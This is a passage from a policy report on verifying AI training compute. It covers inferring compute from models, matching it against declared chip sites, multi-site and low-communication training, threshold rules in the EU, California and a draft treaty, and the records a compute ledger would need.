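- One H100 supplies 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 3.46 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- One site supplies 8,000 times as much, about 2.76 × 10²⁵. This is too little by a factor of 3.6, so the model fails the single-site test.
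- The five sites together supply about 1.38 × 10²⁶. The model passes the summed test if e is at least 0.72.

The table shows how the second result depends on e. The 1.5-fold and sixfold penalties are Epoch AI's figures for eight and 10,000 replicas.

| Efficiency factor | Compute the run needed | Days on all five sites | Result at 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 × 10²⁶ | 72 | Passes with 3.8 × 10²⁵ unused |
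| 0.8 | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 90 | Passes with 1.3 × 10²⁵ unused |
| 0.67 (1.5-fold penalty) | 1.50 × 10²⁶ | 109 | Fails by 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.17 (sixfold penalty) | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 434 | Fails by 4.6 × 10²⁶ |

With the 1.5-fold penalty, the model fails if its training run lasted 100 days and passes if it lasted about 109. Verifiers will rarely know the length of a run to within nine days, so they shouldn't accuse anyone over such a narrow failure.

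The other inputs matter just as much. As utilisation rises from 30% to 50%, its usual range, the compute supplied by the five sites rises from 1.04 × 10²⁶ to 1.73 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the lowest e that passes falls from 0.96 to 0.58. The number format can matter more. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which explains how it estimates the world's stock of AI chips, major developers now widely train in 8-bit formats, and halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed. If the developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the five sites could have supplied 2.76 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model would pass with an e as low as 0.36.

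Even at best, E may be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. At the low end, 3.3 × 10²⁵, each site alone still falls short. At the high end, 3 × 10²⁶, all five together fall short even with no penalty. The verifier can therefore be fairly confident that no single site trained the model in 100 days of 16-bit arithmetic, although one site could have finished the run alone in 362 days. The verifier can't tell whether the five sites together were enough.

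The first test also depends on what counts as one site. Epoch AI treats buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, whether or not a network joins them. If four of the five sites were that close, this rule would count them as one site supplying 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model would pass. The network between the buildings is a better guide for a verifier than the distance.

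### What a pass leaves unexplained

If the developer only spread its run over its own declared chips, the single-site failure was a false alarm. The summed test removes this false alarm, but it can miss a second training run. With e = 1, the declared chips have 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP left over, as much as Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B. The developer could have used that compute to train another model without telling anyone, and the summed test would give the same result.

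The same allowance can hide undeclared chips. The developer could have trained the released model at a secret site and kept the five declared sites for other work. The declared sites' total capacity would still exceed E/e.

Both problems grow with the number of declared chips. If the developer had declared 50 such sites instead of five, the total would be 1.38 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a model inferred to have used 10²⁶ FLOP would leave more than 90% of it unexplained. The summed test is therefore strictest when a developer has barely enough chips, and it weakens as the surplus grows until it is nearly useless.

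A dishonest developer may also have a reason to misstate e. If it used undeclared chips, it benefits from claiming that e was close to 1, because the declared chips then seem sufficient, whereas if it trained a second model on declared chips, it benefits from claiming a low e. In the example, an e of 0.72 would account for all of the declared capacity, although the true figure might be 1. The verifier should therefore assume e = 1 in both cases. This is the assumption most favorable to the developer when the declared chips look insufficient, and it gives the largest possible hidden run when they look sufficient.

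### Several models at once

A developer usually trains more than one model, and if each is tested separately, the verifier can count the same chips more than once. Suppose the five-site developer releases six models in the same 100 days, each inferred to have used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each model passes the single-site test, since one site can supply 2.76 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Together the six need 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than all five sites can supply.

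The verifier therefore has to assign the runs to the sites. Let xᵢⱼ be the compute that site i contributes to run j. An acceptable assignment has to meet three conditions:

- Each run gets enough compute: the contributions to run j add up to at least Eⱼ/eⱼ.
- No site gives more than it has: the contributions from site i add up to at most Kᵢ.
- A site contributes nothing to a run that it could not have taken part in.

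If the values of e are fixed, such an assignment exists exactly when every group of runs fits within the sites that group could have used, so it isn't enough to check each run alone or only the total. This is a version of Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matching two sets.

Suppose fast fibre joins sites A, B and C, while D and E have no fast link to any other site. Three runs need 5 × 10²⁵, 4 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and for now no run can be split across sites that lack a fast link.

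- The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, well below the 1.38 × 10²⁶ that the five sites can supply.
- The two larger runs are each too big for D or E alone, so both must have used A, B and C.
- Together they need 9 × 10²⁵, but A, B and C can supply only 8.3 × 10²⁵.

So at least one of the two larger runs used something the developer has not declared, even though all three models and their total pass the summed test.

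Low-communication training removes this contradiction. If D and E can join a run over ordinary links, the run that needs 4 × 10²⁵ could also have used them. Even if its e was only 0.8, that run would need 5 × 10²⁵, bringing the total for the three runs to 1.2 × 10²⁶, which the five sites can supply. The verifier can therefore no longer rule out that the same chips trained all the models.

In practice, e depends on how many sites an assignment gives to each run, so the verifier can't fix it in advance. If no assignment works with e = 1 for every run, none would work with realistic penalties. An assignment that does work might still fail once those penalties are included.

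A verifier can use dates to narrow the possibilities without the developer's help. Chips can't contribute to a model after it is finished, so the verifier can divide each site's capacity into months and treat each month as a separate site. If the developer had released the 5 × 10²⁵ model after 50 days, A, B and C could have supplied only 4.1 × 10²⁵ by then. This method requires a register that keeps old chip counts. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, rise from 560,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 to 1,475,000 in late November, so a verifier who used the November figure for a model trained in spring would overstate the site's capacity by a factor of 2.6.

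### Declared links and run logs

A list of network links would rule out assignments that depend on fibre the developer doesn't have. It would do little against DiLoCo, which can use ordinary connections, unless the verifier also limits how much data can leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider such limits especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but an external link that can carry only the text that users send and receive. Enforcing the limit would require physical access and monitoring but no access to the developer's code.

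The low-communication methods described earlier make it harder to set such a limit. Suppose it is 1 Mbit/s in each direction, which carries about 31,000 tokens per second at 32 bits each. A replica of a 405-billion-parameter model would fit on 128 H100s. At SparseLoCo's compression rate, each update would be about 109 gigabits and take 30 hours to send. The chips would complete nearly 6,000 inner steps in that time, assuming 40% utilisation and as many tokens per step as each Covenant-72B participant processed. DiLoCo typically uses a few hundred, so training would probably suffer badly. But an update for a 10-billion-parameter model would take only 45 minutes. A limit of this kind could therefore rule out the capped chips as a match for very large models, but not for small ones.

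Run logs narrow the assignment more directly because they record which chips worked on which job. Suppose logs show that D and E spent all 100 days answering users' requests. They then had no capacity for training, so the two larger runs contradict each other again, even if both developers and chips were capable of DiLoCo.

A verifier can also use logs to put an upper limit on the size of a hidden run. In the original five-site example, the declared chips provide 96 million chip-hours over 100 days, and the released model accounts for about 69 million of them if e was 1. Suppose a rule forbids unreported runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a run would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, so to rule one out, the developer must document about 93% of its chip-hours. The released model covers only 72%, so the verifier would need reliable records of most of the remaining work, including inference.

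The logs might be false, so Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, though they say this level of trust would be hard to achieve. They also think identifying a job from outside measurements, such as power use, is likely to be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the verifier.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that verifiers couldn't enforce rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan relies on new verification hardware in data centres and a mutually verified facility for private checks. Until something like this system exists, a verifier may find many possible matches between the inferred compute and declared chips, with few trustworthy ways to rule any out.

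### How loose is a worldwide sum?

If all owners were treated as one, as Shavit suggests, the summed test would compare a model's inferred compute with all the chips in the world. This would cover runs with many owners, but almost any model would pass.

Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in December 2025, with less than 2% at the largest site. That total could have supplied 5.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, enough to train Grok 4 about 100 times.

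The stock has grown quickly since. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li, November 2026) gives a 2.6-fold annual increase in compute capacity, which would bring the 15.7 million to about 41 million by late 2026. That rate seems plausible for the whole stock because quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*), and a stock built from such additions soon grows at a similar rate. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 large sites represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed compute. That implies a total of about 44 million, though some of those sites were still under construction.

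Colossus 2, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, has between 3% and 4% of a stock this size. Much of the apparent increase from under 2% may come from a revised estimate. In a June 2026 table, Epoch AI puts the record at 470,000 H100-equivalents by 23 December 2025, which was already 3% of 15.7 million.

A stock of 41 million could supply about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. A run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the projected frontier for mid-2026, needs less than 2% of that. Even with the sixfold penalty for thousands of replicas, it needs only about 11%.

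Leaving out a very large site would also hardly change the sum. Removing Colossus 2 would lower it by less than 4%, and no realistic model would go from passing to failing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, Google's chip supplier, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the largest site holds.

The total is too uncertain to reveal a missing site anyway. Most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales have 90% intervals that run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it. If the total were equally uncertain, it could be anywhere from 27 million to 62 million, and the gap between the low end and the estimate of 41 million would equal nine sites the size of Colossus 2. Adding many estimates should cancel some of the error, but even a 4% error would be larger than any one site. The data also count chips when they are delivered,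 which may be some time before anyone can use them, and do not subtract retired ones.

National totals allow a tighter check, but still a loose one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. China's share of the 41 million H100-equivalents would be about 4 million, which could supply 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. A run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use less than a fifth of that.

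For a single owner, the difference between the tests depends on how it has distributed its chips. The table uses the estimated mid-June 2026 capacity of the sites that Epoch AI tracked under three companies' names. The last two columns give the compute these chips could supply in 100 days at 40% utilisation.

| Owner | Sites with chips | Largest site (H100-equivalents) | All sites (H100-equivalents) | Largest site (FLOP) | All sites (FLOP) |
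|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13 | 310,000 | 1,700,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 5.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Meta | 4 | 760,000 | 1,300,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 × 10²⁷ |
| SpaceXAI | 2 | 560,000 | 840,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |

Suppose each company released a model with an inferred compute of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Meta's would narrowly pass the single-site test. Google's would fail it by a wide margin but pass the summed test with any e above 0.43. SpaceXAI's would also fail the single-site test, and would pass the summed test only if e was at least 0.86. The choice of test therefore matters much more for Google, which has the most sites, than for a company that concentrates its chips.

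These sums generously assume that every chip was available for one run. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products. This uncertainty matters far more than whether e is 0.8 or 1. Owners also rent chips to one another. Anthropic, for example, uses SpaceXAI's older site, Colossus 1. The total compute at an owner's sites is therefore not the same as the compute its own developers can use.

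### Is matching by site obsolete?

Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with minimal loss of efficiency. They conclude that verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. If they are right, the size of the largest possible model can't be inferred from the size of the largest site. They chose this pessimistic assumption so that their proposals would still work in bad conditions, but developers have already come close to this kind of training across a few large sites.

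Frontier developers can also fail the single-site test for innocent reasons. To train a model with more than 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the sites in the table, Google would have to combine sites or train for longer than 100 days. A verifier who treated each failure as a sign of undeclared chips would mostly investigate companies that had declared all their chips.

Cheating would make the single-site test even less reliable, because a state that breaks a ban would probably split its runs among many smaller sites, as Scher and Thiergart expect. The test might therefore work well for years and then fail once an agreement gives someone a reason to evade it. The summed test has a similar problem if a state hides chips, because it only covers what the state has declared.

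However, a pass does show that the developer had an ordinary way to train the model, and the verifier can establish this without knowing e, the number of replicas or the links between sites. Many models will pass, partly because the largest sites have grown so quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At 40% utilisation, a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP takes 100 days on about 720,000 H100-equivalents. Five sites had more than that by late November 2026: Colossus 2, OpenAI's Abilene, New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta.

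The test can also direct attention to countries or developers without sites of this size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough for about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If a developer with only sites like this one released a model with an inferred training compute of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the verifier would know that it needed at least seven of them, a much longer run or chips elsewhere. The summed test for all of China would not flag the same model. Public data can't settle such a case, though, because Epoch AI's map of large sites covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026.

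The single-site test therefore still works as a first screen, as long as the verifier responds to a failure with questions rather than an accusation. The verifier can ask the developer which sites took part, when, and how they exchanged updates, then check whether that assignment leaves enough capacity for the developer's other models. If the developer names its sites, the verifier can inspect the logs and links of a few sites instead of considering every possible combination. A developer that refuses to answer could still pass the summed test, but only because that test assumes every declared chip was available for the run.

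## How should verifiers add up chips across sites and owners?

The summed test needs a total for the declared chips, and simple addition can give the wrong one. Two companies may declare the same chip. A site may have had half as many chips in March as in June. Three owners may each report a third of a training run without anyone adding the thirds together. Existing rules help only a little, because most measure a single model or a single cluster.

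### Rules that count a model's compute

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Its developer, or "provider", must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to Rahman's summary, California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires transparency and incident reports from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Both thresholds apply regardless of where the training happened or how many sites took part.

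The EU's AI Office began supervising providers in August 2025. It was due to gain full enforcement powers in August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

A developer can't get below these thresholds by training in stages. In the EU, providers must count the compute used for pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, as PPC Land explains. California's total also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU has a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. For that threshold, the compute used to train a larger model also counts toward the total of any distilled model that learns to imitate it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose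 AI models* (2025).

Providers in the EU can estimate compute by tracking the use of their chips or by calculating it from the model's architecture. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). For a multi-site run, tracking chips gives an accurate estimate only if somebody adds up the chips at every site.

The rules are less clear when several organisations train a model together. In the EU, the coordinator of a consortium usually counts as the provider, though this depends on the case. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power one "person" has used or intends to use, so a court might have to decide whether several owners count as one person.

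Under another EU test, anyone who modifies an existing model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. In a long chain of small improvements, like the one that produced Teutonic-I, every contributor could stay below a third.

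### Rules that count clusters

Rules on hardware have to define which chips belong together. The most detailed definition is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The table compares this definition with those in two earlier American rules.

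| Rule | Minimum size | What makes chips one cluster | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second | "physically co-located in a single datacenter", with links above 100 Gbit/s | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Reporting rule proposed under the order | 10²⁰ operations per second | Links above 300 Gbit/s | Proposed in 2024 |
| Draft agreement | More than 16 H100-equivalents | "physically co-located", or links above 25 Gbit/s, or "networked to perform workloads together" | Proposal |

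In 16-bit arithmetic, about 100,000 H100s perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Two data centres with 60,000 H100s each would have escaped the executive order, because neither reached that threshold by itself. The proposed rule would have covered them if fast fibre joined them, but not if they trained with Streaming DiLoCo, which needs only 1 to 5 Gbit/s of bandwidth.

The draft agreement also requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP, and bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same figures. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the limit for an unregistered cluster, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, training in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. But two such clusters could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year, and four in about six months, if splitting the run wasted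 no compute.

The agreement already forbids this, because clusters that work on one run count as a single cluster regardless of link speed. But this rule is hard to enforce. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that an evader could hide thousands of chips in small groups and, if inspectors found one group, deny that it was part of a larger operation. The 25 Gbit/s condition doesn't help, since INTELLECT-1's links ran at 4 Gbit/s or less. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* also treats low-communication training as a threat to rules based on link speed.

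### Splitting a run to stay below a limit

Compute structuring means splitting or disguising a computation to avoid regulation. The term comes from finance, where people break up a large payment to avoid reporting rules. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe three methods. A developer can train in successive jobs, each continuing from the previous job's model. It can run several replicas at once under different cloud accounts. Or it can make training look like something else, such as a weather simulation.

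Kryś and colleagues expect low-communication methods to make parallel splitting much easier. They add that cloud providers would struggle to detect such splitting without sharing information.

Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers verify their customers' identities, keep basic records of each job and report large jobs to a central body. Detection would then work like this:

1. Flag a job as possible training if its total compute, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeds a limit. For a rule at 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest a compute limit of 10²⁴.
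2. Add up a customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another.
3. Add up the customer's flagged jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. Inspect the customer if either total, or the two combined, exceeds the legal threshold or a limit on speed.

Disguising a job doesn't help much against the first step, because fake activity can only add to its compute and traffic.

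The third step depends heavily on the data limit. Seferis and Fist would set it a few orders of magnitude below ordinary training traffic. SparseLoCo reduced traffic about 890-fold, so the limit would have to be at least three orders of magnitude below ordinary traffic to catch it. Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the parts of a run exchange almost no data, as when a developer trains separate experts and combines them only at the end.

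The method also examines one customer at a time. If three independent companies shared a training run, nobody would add their jobs together, however much data they exchanged. The method covers only rented chips, but many of the largest developers own theirs.

### Why count memory as well as speed?

Rahman, who also works at MIRI, simulated a developer that keeps every cluster within the draft agreement's original limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The clusters have ordinary 100 Mbit/s internet connections and train for up to about two years. The table shows the cheapest setups. Its compute figures are what a single site would have needed for the same result, so they already account for the efficiency lost by training across sites.

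| Compute (FLOP) | Clusters | Chips in each cluster | Memory in each cluster | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 16 GH200s | 2,304 GB | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | 50 A100s | 4,000 GB | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | $3.8 billion |

The larger figures are rough. Rahman based the simulator on experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters, and extrapolated from there.

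Crossing a legal threshold would take less hardware than the table suggests, because the laws count all operations performed, including wasted ones. In the second row, the efficiency factor is 0.37, so the 34 clusters would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Thirteen of those clusters would pass the EU's threshold, although the resulting model would be worse.

The middle rows show a gap in the original definition. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s, so they stayed within the limit, but they have more than three times the memory and can hold a much larger model. Rahman therefore proposed also counting any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI has since added this to the draft agreement.

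The memory limit reduces the largest model that fits in an unregistered cluster from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader with a large compute budget must either train a model too small for the budget or divide a larger model's layers among several clusters and compress what they exchange. Rahman estimates that matching the original quality would take about five times as many clusters and that a 10²⁵ FLOP model would cost about 50% more. In an earlier blog post, MIRI gives the same number of clusters but estimates that the cost would nearly double.

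The new limit doesn't affect the first and last rows, because 16 H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes and the rule covers only clusters above that. The cheapest way to break the draft agreement's ban, using two clusters for $1.6 million, is therefore still possible. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit may have to fall to about 8 H100-equivalents. The same 32 H100s would then have to be split across at least four locations, which would be only a minor obstacle.

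Lower limits bring more chips into the register, but verifiers still need a way to add those chips up.

### What should a ledger record?

A ledger that records both the chips and their use could produce the totals a verifier needs. Published proposals contain some of the rules for such a ledger. Others are inferences from the evidence on multi-site training, and the table marks them as such.

| Rule | Error it prevents | Origin |
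|---|---|---|
| One entry per chip, identified by serial number | Counting a chip twice | Draft agreement |
| Separate fields for owner, host, operator and user | Treating several declarations of a chip as several chips | Inference |
| Chip type, memory and peak speed in each number format | Treating old and new chips as equal | Type from the draft agreement, the rest inferred from its cluster definition |
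| Chip-hours spent on each job | Missing chips that join or leave during a run | Inference, using the workload declarations in the draft agreement |
| The same run identifier at every site | Leaving the parts of a run unadded | Inference, extending Seferis and Fist's method to several customers |
| A link from each run to the model it started from | Splitting a run into successive parts | Inference from the EU's and California's cumulative totals |
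| Separate totals by run, owner and state | Using one total for different purposes | Inference |

Verifiers can count the same chips more than once if owners, hosts, operators and users each declare them. Suppose an investment fund owns 10,000 H100s, a property company houses them, a cloud company operates them, and a developer abroad rents them. If all four truthfully declare 10,000 chips, a verifier who adds the declarations gets 40,000. At 40% utilisation, 40,000 chips could supply 1.38 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, but the real 10,000 could supply only 3.46 × 10²⁵. The false surplus of about 10²⁶ FLOP would make the summed test easier to pass, so it could hide a large run on undeclared chips.

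If the verifier keeps one entry per serial number, the four declarations provide different fields of the same 10,000 entries. The verifier can also check the declarations against one another. If the fund lists chips that the property company says it never received, the verifier knows which chips to ask about. The draft agreement requires serial numbers only "where available", so for chips without them the verifier would have to match declarations by building, type and quantity.

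**Chip-hours.** *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tested what happens when chips come and go during a run. Four learners that were always available trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens, and others joined at times to imitate a daily cycle of spare capacity. The total computation was the same with or without the extra learners. With 300% extra learners, training took 0.62 times as long, and the average score on text tests was 60.7, against 60.6 without them.

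The extra learners were present for half of the computation, which explains the 0.62. If four learners would have taken 100 days alone, the faster run looks like this:

- Four learners do half of the work in 50 days.
- Sixteen learners do the other half in 12.5 days.
- The run takes 62.5 days and uses 4 × 62.5 + 12 × 12.5 = 400 learner-days.

On 80% of those days, an inspector would find four learners at work. Multiplying four by the length of the run would give 250 learner-days, which is 37.5% too low. On the remaining days, the inspector would find 16 learners and calculate 1,000 learner-days, which is 2.5 times the correct total. To get the correct total, the inspector needs a record of each learner's hours.

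The draft agreement's chip register would not show the change. Parties update it every 90 days and give notice before they move chips, but the extra chips in this example only switch from one job to another and never have to move. The ledger therefore also needs usage records. These could come from operators, who may have to declare under the agreement what their chips are doing, and the treaty's technical body can check the declarations by rerunning some of the work.

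Data-parallel training gained less from the extra chips. With 300% more learners it took 20% less time, and with smaller additions it was slightly slower. So chips that join and leave are likely to be a bigger problem for accounting if developers adopt methods like Decoupled DiLoCo.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on two types of Google's TPU chips at once. The paper's text lists them as v5e and v5p, but a caption lists v6e instead of v5e. Either way, one type had at least twice the peak speed of the other. The team adjusted the number of chips in each learner to suit the chips' memory, and the slowest learner was only 18% behind the fastest. Learners that run at similar speeds may therefore contain quite different numbers of chips.

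A plain chip count would be misleading in such a run. According to Rahman's hardware list, a v5e equals about 0.20 H100s and a v5p about 0.46, so a thousand of each equal about 660 H100s. A verifier who assumed all 2,000 chips were v5ps would get about 930, or about 400 if they assumed all were v5es.

Peak speed also depends on the number format, so the ledger should record which format each run used. The draft agreement counts operations either in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

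The draft agreement requires a state to report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, including the code, the data and the expected compute. The technical body could then issue an identifier for the run, which every participating site would attach to its chip-hours. To calculate the run's total compute, verifiers would multiply the chip-hours with that identifier by each chip's peak speed and utilisation, then add up the results.

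To catch sequential splitting, developers also have to name the model each run started from. Suppose a developer trains a model in four consecutive jobs of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, with each job continuing from the last. No single job reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, but verifiers can trace the final model back through all four and count 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

The same links would cover the separately trained experts that Seferis and Fist's method can miss. If a base model used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and three experts each start from it and use another 3 × 10²⁵, each expert's training history totals 5 × 10²⁵. The combined model took 1.1 × 10²⁶, but adding the three histories would give 1.5 × 10²⁶ because it counts the base model three times.

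An owner's total has to be calculated differently from a model's. The four training jobs behind the experts used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP of chip time, and the owner's account should show exactly that amount even if the developer also releases the base model and each expert. Each of those models has its own cumulative total, and the totals overlap, so adding them would count some of the compute more than once.

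### Three owners, one run

Three companies, A, B and C, each own 10,000 H100s and train one model together for 100 days at 40% utilisation. Each supplies 3.46 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the run uses 1.04 × 10²⁶. A rule applies above 10²⁶. Company A coordinates the run. A verifier could assign the compute in three ways:

| Method | A | B | C | Sum | Who exceeds 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the coordinator | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | 0 | 0 | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | A |
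| The full amount to every owner | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | 3.11 × 10²⁶ | All three |
| A share to each owner | 3.46 × 10²⁵ | 3.46 × 10²⁵ | 3.46 × 10²⁵ | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | Nobody |

Assigning everything to A gives the regulator one company to deal with, much as the EU's usual treatment of consortia does. But in the chip accounts, A then appears to have used three times the compute its chips could supply, as if it had hidden 20,000 H100s. B and C each appear to have had 10,000 idle chips, which they could later claim to have used for some other model. A coordinator may also own no chips, like Macrocosmos, which rented the hardware for Orion-100B.

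Assigning the full amount to every owner prevents owners from avoiding the rule by taking on partners. But it also counts the run three times in any national or worldwide total, and it is harsh on small contributors. In the Pluralis-8B run, outsiders together supplied the equivalent of about two H100s, yet each would be responsible for the whole model. A company that only rents out its chips may not know what the customer is training.

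Counting only each owner's share of a training run gives the correct chip totals but lets every owner avoid the rule. If ten owners split the run instead of three, each share would be only about 10²⁵ FLOP.

Verifiers should probably use shares for the owners' accounts and the run's total for the legal threshold. Each owner's account should record its share of the run, because the accounts have to match the chips. The threshold should apply to the total for the run identifier. If that total exceeds the threshold, the coordinator would have to report the run, and every company that knowingly supplied chips would have to confirm its part. No published proposal sets out this combination, but it needs only the fields already in the ledger.

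Verifiers also have to base shares on actual use. If B had left the run after 50 days, the total would have been 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the rule would not have applied, but a count of chips on the first day would have suggested that it did.

This example is close to the threshold, so the verifier needs better data than a list of chips. At an average utilisation of 38.5%, the run would have used just under 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's 30% margin of error would allow estimates from about 7.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.35 × 10²⁶. If the companies could prove the number of parameters and tokens, the verifier could determine whether the run crossed the threshold.

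Estimating training compute from the model's quality would probably not reveal the violation, an error the ledger would avoid. If the efficiency factor was 0.8, the finished model would look like it came from a single-site run of 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

It is less obvious how to count work that never reached the model, like the rejected updates in Covenant-72B. The chips were busy, so an owner's account should include those hours. But according to PPC Land, the EU counts computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, and the computation behind rejected updates arguably doesn't. The ledger could record accepted and rejected work separately, so that verifiers could use the relevant figure for each rule.

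### Runs without a coordinator

If a decentralised run had no central server or organiser at all, there would be nobody to register it or hand out an identifier.

The participants still have to start from the same model, or they couldn't use one another's updates. A fingerprint of that model, which any participant can calculate from the file, could serve as the run's identifier. Two owners who have never met would then report the same identifier. A participant who joins late might have only the current version, so the network would also have to publish the original fingerprint. Blockchain networks already keep such public records, though they list account IDs instead of the people behind them.

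Deciding who is responsible is harder. Suppose 1,000 owners with 30 H100s each replace companies A, B and C. Each owner supplies only 0.1% of the run, so giving them all the duties of a large developer would be unreasonable. A regulator might instead deal with whoever pays the participants, maintains the software or releases the finished model. The EU already imposes duties on whoever places a model on the market, so it would have someone to deal with unless the model was released anonymously.

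The draft agreement would at least register these owners' chips, since 30 H100s are above its limit. But 1,875 owners with 16 H100s each could supply the same compute, and none of their chips would have to be registered. The verifier would have to find those chips by other means.

### Runs across several states

If A, B and C are in different countries, each national authority may see only 3.46 × 10²⁵ FLOP. All three could honestly report that no company under their control had reached 10²⁶ FLOP. The need to add up a run's compute across borders is a strong argument for keeping run totals in one international ledger, even if states keep the detailed records at home.

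States also need to agree on which state's total includes each chip, since a chip can be located in one state, owned by a company from a second and used by a company from a third. Location is the best basis for reconciliation, because the state where a chip is located can send inspectors to it. The ledger can also produce totals by the nationality of owners or users, but adding these to the totals by location would count the same chips again.

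The draft agreement requires each state to register the chips in its jurisdiction and report any run by an entity there. It also requires American and Chinese inspectors to be at "the training facility" and approve a large run in writing before it starts. A run across three countries has three facilities, and it isn't clear whether approval at one would cover the others. If inspectors approved a run identifier together with a list of sites, no site could join the run unless it was on the list.

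A shared identifier may also expose a missing contributor. Suppose C's country refuses to take part. The ledger then shows 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP from A and B, but the model's parameter and token counts imply 1.04 × 10²⁶, so a third of the compute must have come from somewhere else. That gap is only slightly larger than the EU's permitted error of 30%, so it would justify an investigation but little more. If the verifier instead estimated compute from benchmark scores, which can be wrong by a factor of 3, it would not notice the gap.

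### What would a shared ledger reveal?

The ledger would contain information that companies and governments guard closely. Run totals would show competitors how large a developer's next model will be and roughly when it will be finished. Users' names would reveal a cloud company's customers. A list of chips by building would be useful to thieves, spies and, in a war, anyone choosing targets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their agreement could leak sensitive information.

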